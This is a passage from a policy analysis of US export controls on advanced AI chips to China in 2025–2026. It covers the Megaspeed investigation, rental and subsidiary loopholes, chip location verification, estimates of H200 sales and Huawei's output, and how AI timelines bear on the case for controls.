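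Nvidia and the *New York Times* also disagree about sales after June 2025. The newspaper reported that Speedmatrix received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given it permission. If so, the department allowed shipments to a company it had spent a year investigating for diversion.

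NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to the Chinese company Alibaba. Inspectors could have found every chip in Malaysia while Alibaba was using many of them. That would not be diversion, and it might not have broken any rule under BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. As of mid-November, prosecutors had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that the authorities have not established any wrongdoing.

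### Thirteen months without a listing

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have restricted it without proof of a crime. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted this for months, and the State and War Departments and the US trade representative supported it too. But the decision was up to Commerce, which he said "has the pen".

BIS added neither Megaspeed nor any other company to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Over that period it held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Washington had also suspended the rule that extended the list to majority-owned affiliates of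 listed companies.

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would upset Beijing in a way that fining Western companies does not. This probably explains why penalties reached record levels while the list barely changed. The near-freeze required no rule change, and it let Chinese companies that BIS would otherwise have listed keep buying many goods without a licence.

The 23 November listing covered Megaspeed and six companies linked to it, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing of its unit "erroneous" and denied that it had diverted restricted chips. DeepSeek and CXMT were still not on the list.

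### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Uncertainty about whether a rule is in force can also weaken it. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters began to ask whether the older requirement was suspended too.

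BIS took a year to settle the question. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It claimed that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on buying the best chips abroad. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance saying that the licence requirement had applied all along.

Bloomberg reported that officials spent the following week arguing over whether the policy had left a loophole, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without licences. If BIS is right, any such sales were illegal and the sellers could face penalties, whereas the critics' reading implies that the administration legalised them by accident. The buyers would have received the chips in either case.

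BIS could have issued clearer guidance in May 2025 with almost no effort. Its failure to do so may have been an oversight, but it benefited the chip sellers as much as a deliberate exemption would have.

### Rented chips before November 2026

Chinese companies could use restricted chips by renting them, without a subsidiary or a smuggler. Senator Maria Cantwell's letter to Lutnick cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

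One case gives a sense of scale. In 2025 a Chinese company rented 300 servers in Malaysia to train a model, with at most 2,400 Nvidia chips between them (Shilov, in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*). If these were H100s, their total processing performance was

2,400 × 15,800 ≈ 38 million TPP

That is about three times what the November 2026 rule allows without a licence, although Shilov considered it a modest cluster. Other deals were larger. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* cites a report of a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's newest servers for one Chinese technology company. In 2026 Nvidia asked buyers to rent no more than half of their capacity to Chinese firms, which suggests that some buyers had been close to that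 share.

These reports do not provide a total, but they suggest that the count of chips inside China understates what Chinese developers could use, perhaps by a lot. They also make it harder to judge enforcement by looking at one channel alone. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expect that tighter limits on renting would increase the pressure to smuggle, while more H200 sales would reduce demand for rented chips. A fall in smuggling might therefore mean only that renting had become easier.

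### Location verification

BIS can't inspect every data centre, so Congress and some researchers want chips to report where they are. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with servers whose positions are known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

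d = 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

Tang and Tran estimate the precision of early versions at a few hundred miles. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, but both are more than 1,000 miles from China, so it is enough to tell whether a chip has been moved from either place to China, which is the most important question there. A chip's location doesn't show who is renting it.

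The software would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose that 20,000 of a million chips have been diverted, and that the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

0.9 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 980,000 = 27,800 chips

of which 18,000, or 65%, really are in the wrong place. Inspectors who chose chips at random would find one diverted chip in fifty. These figures are also invented, and the result gets worse quickly if the software makes more mistakes.

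Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The main burden is likely to be installing it and handling false alarms. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest buyers, but that he would gladly use the tool if it helped them get chips. More ambitious ideas would be far more demanding. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to meter a chip's computations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

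Nvidia has objected most strongly to remote shutdown. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). That is a serious argument against a kill switch, but it applies only weakly to location checks, which don't let anyone disable a chip.

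In early November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for South-East Asian companies that wanted to be its official cloud partners, which get preferential access to chips. The wider requirement of 30 November covers all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites in person.

The requirement has two gaps. Infobae reports that the tool did not by default share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government, so somebody has to make customers hand over the data. Smugglers that aren't cloud companies also have no reason to install it. A law could require every exported chip to report its location, as the Chip Security Act would allow, which would give investigators a reason to look into any chip that stopped reporting.

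### When exposure leads to tightening

The allegations against Megaspeed were public for more than a year before BIS acted. The *New York Times* published its investigation in October 2025, but BIS did not list the company or restrict the renting of chips abroad until after the scandal in November 2026, when it did both within about two weeks. Malaysia changed course faster. Its trade minister said on 10 November that there was no investigation of Speedmatrix, and his ministry had announced one by 13 November.

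Evidence of diversion alone was therefore not enough to make officials act. The later stories involved a suspected spy and the head of the world's best-known chip company, and appeared around an election. They made it embarrassing for officials to keep doing nothing, much as the 1998 reports about Loral and Hughes did for satellites.

Controls that officials write in a hurry after a scandal may not match the problem well. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion for the five countries it singles out, and does not show how much more new licences would achieve than better enforcement of the old ones. The rule also creates more work for BIS, which already had too few investigators for its existing leads. Unless Congress funds more investigators,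 BIS will depend heavily on data centres to report their own Chinese customers.

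## Estimates of what loosening would gain and cost

Better enforcement is worth paying for only if the controls do more good than harm. People who want to loosen the controls argue that sales of older chips would add little to China's computing power, that refusing to sell speeds up Chinese chip making, and that lost revenue hurts American research. Researchers have quantified parts of each claim, but most of them already had a position in the debate, so their assumptions deserve as much attention as their results.

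### How much worse an H200 is

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the H200 with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by what the same amount of work costs on each, rather than by Nvidia's performance claims. Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference (running a trained model), which makes selling China the older chip look nearly harmless.

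Take training first. A server with eight B300s performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and one with eight H200s performs 16 quadrillion. A Chinese developer therefore needs 2.25 H200 servers to match each B300 server. At typical rental prices, those cost 23% more. They also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and 1.52 times as much power. The institute assumes that servers account for 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so the H200 cluster costs

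0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

times as much. The institute puts the extra cost at around 50% and expects Beijing to pay part of it. For inference, it finds the two chips almost equally cost-effective on many tasks, with Blackwell up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best.

The training estimate depends on developers using 8-bit numbers. A B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and an H200 can't calculate with 4-bit numbers directly. A developer who could train entirely at 4 bits would get about five times as much training per dollar from B300s as from H200s. As of December 2025, the institute knew of nobody doing this at scale.

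*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, defends the sales partly by noting that the H200 belongs to Hopper, a chip family Nvidia first released in 2022. But a chip's age doesn't reliably show how useful it is. The Institute for Progress found that developers had used each recent chip generation for frontier training for about four years, and that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips. ITIF's argument does get stronger as American developers replace their Hopper chips.

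### Three million chips or 880,000

The Institute for Progress estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this to between 1.3 and 4 times if developers keep using 8-bit numbers, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American developers make full use of 4-bit numbers. Each range mostly reflects uncertainty about how much China would buy. In the most aggressive scenario, selling the B30A, the half-sized Blackwell chip that Trump refused to allow, could have given China slightly more new computing power than the United States.

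These scenarios assume that Beijing spends up to $15 billion on subsidies, that some Blackwell chips still reach China illegally, and that chip makers may shift production away from Blackwell to serve Chinese buyers. They also assume no limit on sales, but the January 2026 rule set one.

An estimate by Chris McGuire, the former official who later questioned Commerce's security reviews, is easier to adapt to what BIS actually approved. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that three million H200s would contain about 9% of all the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May. Counting AMD's chips as if they were H200s, that is

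9% × 879,868 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 2.6%

of Nvidia's output. It sounds small, but McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's own production in 2026 is just under 3% of Nvidia's. The approved chips would therefore have nearly doubled China's new supply.

Far fewer arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to 25 October, and then stopped. Prices in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys

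2,400,000,000 ÷ 37,500 = 64,000 chips

or rather more if Nvidia charged less for the chip alone. The table compares the three quantities, with Huawei's output at 3% of Nvidia's in every row.

| H200s reaching China in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Rest of Nvidia's output as a multiple of China's new supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33 |
| 64,000 (rough estimate of sales) | 0.2% | 31 |
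| 879,868 (approved by May) | 2.6% | 17 |
| 3,000,000 (McGuire's scenario) | 9% | 8 |

The last column compares only two companies, leaving out other chip makers on both sides and chips that are smuggled or rented. The rest of Nvidia's output goes to buyers worldwide. McGuire's measure, TPP, also counts Blackwell's 4-bit speed, which developers may not use, so it probably understates what H200s would add to training.

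Still, the estimates depend more on the number of chips sold than on almost any other assumption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise distinguishes between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling several million. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) conclude that export rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China one generation of chips behind.

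The January rule does limit quantity, but it ties the limit to American sales of the same product, which could go badly wrong with a newer chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that 3.1 million Blackwells would be in use worldwide by the end of 2025. If 85% of them were in the United States, as CNAS estimated for the H200, and BIS raised its performance limits to admit them, the same 50% rule would allow

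3,100,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 million

Blackwells to go to China. The best of these have more than three times the TPP of an H200.

### Huawei's output

Critics of the controls have some good evidence that Huawei has gained from them. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that the company expected its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60% that year and aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had expected all of China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, although other estimates were higher. DeepSeek also optimised its V4 model, released in April, for Huawei's chips, and gave Huawei but not Nvidia early access to it.

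But Huawei started from a very small base. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* estimates that 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips amount to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The target is also no higher than McGuire expected. His middle case for 2026 was a million Huawei chips, half of them the older Ascend 910C.

Huawei's chips are not improving quickly either. According to its published plans, the Ascend 950 models have less processing power than the earlier 910C, and none of its chips will match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. McGuire compared these plans with Nvidia's and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Both companies could miss their targets, but Huawei would have to far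 exceed its own to close the gap.

The main obstacles are manufacturing and memory. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines and gets fewer usable chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Huawei must also find high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for those chips. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, because it lacked HBM.

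As of November 2026 no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent samples of a fairly recent type, HBM3E, to Chinese chip designers. Only 20% to 30% of its output worked, against about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to start

70 ÷ 25 = 2.8

times as many memory stacks to end up with the same number of good ones. CXMT planned limited production by the end of 2026 and more in 2027.

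The shortage has raised prices. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of its next accelerator by 20% to 50% in two months.

Restrictions on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory stop it from making enough chips to serve them. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so it gains little from more customers except higher prices. Those prices help pay for new factories, but refusing to sell H200s probably does little to increase Huawei's output now. The Institute for Progress similarly concludes that American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones.

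SMIC wants to increase its advanced capacity fivefold in two years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that export controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC. If SMIC succeeds and CXMT solves its problems with memory, Huawei will be able to make each sale that Nvidia gives up, and the argument for selling will be much stronger than it is now.

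### What Chinese companies bought

Four Nvidia products have tested whether China would buy American chips when Washington allowed it.

| Chip | American position | Result in China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licensed from August 2025 | Beijing told companies to stop buying; 700,000 chips sat idle |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Designed for the Chinese market | Beijing told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their orders in September 2025 |
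| H200 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Several companies got about 10,000 each |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Complies with the controls | Three companies had ordered more than 3 million by October 2026 |

The Decoder describes the first two cases in *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* and *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. In both, the companies wanted to buy the chips and the Chinese government stopped them.

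The H200 followed a similar course, with more reversals. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia was restarting production because it had orders from many Chinese customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. By May the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July, according to a report that CNA cites, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

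China imports chips for the work its own chips do worst and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei, which is a sensible policy from Beijing's point of view.

CNA also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. At $37,500 each, those chips would be worth $22.5 billion, more than nine times the Hopper revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. CNA's figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sales. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, which might explain why chips would collect in Hong Kong.

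Orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card much weaker than the H200, show unmet demand but may overstate its size. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, so orders for 3 million cards would yield only 150,000 to 300,000. A buyer that expects to get a tenth of its order has a good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. The unofficial price of an H200 server, which roughly tripled in a year to about $900,000, is a better sign of demand.

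People disagree about why Beijing holds back purchases that Chinese companies want. ITIF thinks Beijing prefers to support Chinese chip makers even if their products are worse, so the American ban on sales "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". McGuire thinks Beijing almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The H200 decision a few months later fits his explanation, but Beijing then restricted the H200 too, which fits ITIF's better. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate within China in which one camp wants to buy the best available chips to speed up AI development, so the government may not have had a single motive.

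ITIF's explanation counts against its own conclusion, because if Beijing will protect Huawei whatever Washington does, permission to sell will bring American companies less revenue than they hope and do little to slow Huawei down.

### What the controls cost American companies

The broadest evidence of harm to American companies comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. Together, the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. The study found no evidence that the suppliers moved their business relationships to the United States or friendly countries.

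Chip companies argue that lost sales leave less money for research. The fall in profits reported in the study makes that plausible, but a company can protect its research budget by cutting other spending. The results are also averages across many kinds of supplier, from a period before demand for AI chips reached its present level.

Nvidia has done very well without China. In March 2026 dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reported that its quarterly revenue had grown by 73% and that it expected about 77% growth in the following quarter, assuming no data-centre sales to China. The same report says that China once provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue. If Nvidia could regain that share without losing any other sales, its data-centre revenue would rise by

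0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 25%

That is a lot of money, but for now it is close to an upper limit because chips for China take scarce capacity from Nvidia's other products.

The controls would cost Nvidia more if American spending on AI fell, because the company would then have spare chips and China would be the obvious place to sell them. Companies that make chip-making machines already have more to lose, because they still get a large share of their revenue from China. The claim that controls reduce research funding is therefore weak for Nvidia in 2026 but more serious for the toolmakers, whose machines are the most important to keep out of China.

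### The lag in AI models

If the controls work, they should eventually limit the quality of Chinese AI models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

This can't show how much the controls have achieved, because

observed lag = lag without controls + lag that the controls cause

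and only the observed lag is known. Seven months could mean that Chinese developers would have been seven months behind anyway, or that they would have been nearly level. There is no second China without export controls to compare with.

The American rules also never cut Chinese developers off completely. The Institute for Progress says Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. They can also learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models, which reduces their lag but does not relieve their shortage of chips.

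A rough calculation suggests that they have done well with what they have. According to McGuire, the computing power used to train a frontier model grows about 4.2-fold a year. In seven months it grows by a factor of

4.2^(7 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.3

If only computing power mattered, a seven-month lag would mean that Chinese developers train their best models with a little under half the computing power that American developers use. The gap in new supply is far larger. Chinese developers must be making up the difference, perhaps by improving their engineering, getting chips from elsewhere, or using more of their chips for training and fewer for serving customers.

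The two sides cite different Chinese companies as evidence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) points to Zhipu, whose GLM-5 model, according to the paper, matches American coding ability and relies entirely on Chinese chips. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Both can be right, because a company can build a good model on Chinese chips and still fall behind when the next one needs several times as many.

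The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because a seven-month lag leaves a model further behind when AI is improving faster.

### When very capable AI arrives

Much of the disagreement stems from different forecasts about AI. Brookings cites a January 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They argue that if AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at all intellectual work, the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. The first country to build such a system might gain an advantage that others couldn't easily copy, so delaying a rival even briefly would be valuable.

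The Brookings article, published in February 2026, accepts this reasoning but argues that AI progress has reached a plateau. If so, a delay of a few years achieves little, and the United States gives up sales in the world's largest chip market while Chinese suppliers improve. AI systems kept improving quickly in 2026, which counts against the plateau claim. But rapid progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, so the argument still has some force for anyone who expects it to take decades.

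Whether refusing to sell chips to China helps can depend on when decisive AI systems arrive. Suppose that the refusal cuts China's new computing power by a third each year until 2030, and that the extra business for Huawei then leaves China with 10% more than it would otherwise have had. The control would have helped if decisive systems arrive in 2028, but may have made things worse if they arrive in 2036.

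This reversal happens only if the control speeds up Chinese chip making. On the evidence of 2026, that effect is small, because Huawei lacks memory and manufacturing capacity and because Beijing supports it anyway. Without the effect, a later date makes the control less valuable but doesn't make it backfire. The longer the expected wait, the more the controls on chip-making machines matter compared with those on chips, since today's H200s will be obsolete and China's computing power will depend on its own factories.

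Part of the case for controls does not depend on superintelligence. Carnegie argues that computing power brings a compounding commercial advantage, because more chips make better products, which earn more revenue for research. Someone who expects only steady AI progress could want to keep that advantage, though it is probably a weaker reason than superintelligence to give up chip sales.

A government doesn't know the date and has to decide anyway. Let p be the probability that very capable AI arrives soon, B the benefit of the control if it does, and C the net cost of the control if it doesn't. Keeping the control makes sense when

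p × B > (1 − p) × C

p needs to be only about 9% if B is ten times C, but more than 50% if B and C are equal. Defenders of the controls therefore don't have to believe that superintelligence is likely soon if they think losing the lead would be much worse than losing the sales. Their argument is weaker if China can rent or smuggle most of what it can't buy, because then B is small no matter when superintelligence arrives.
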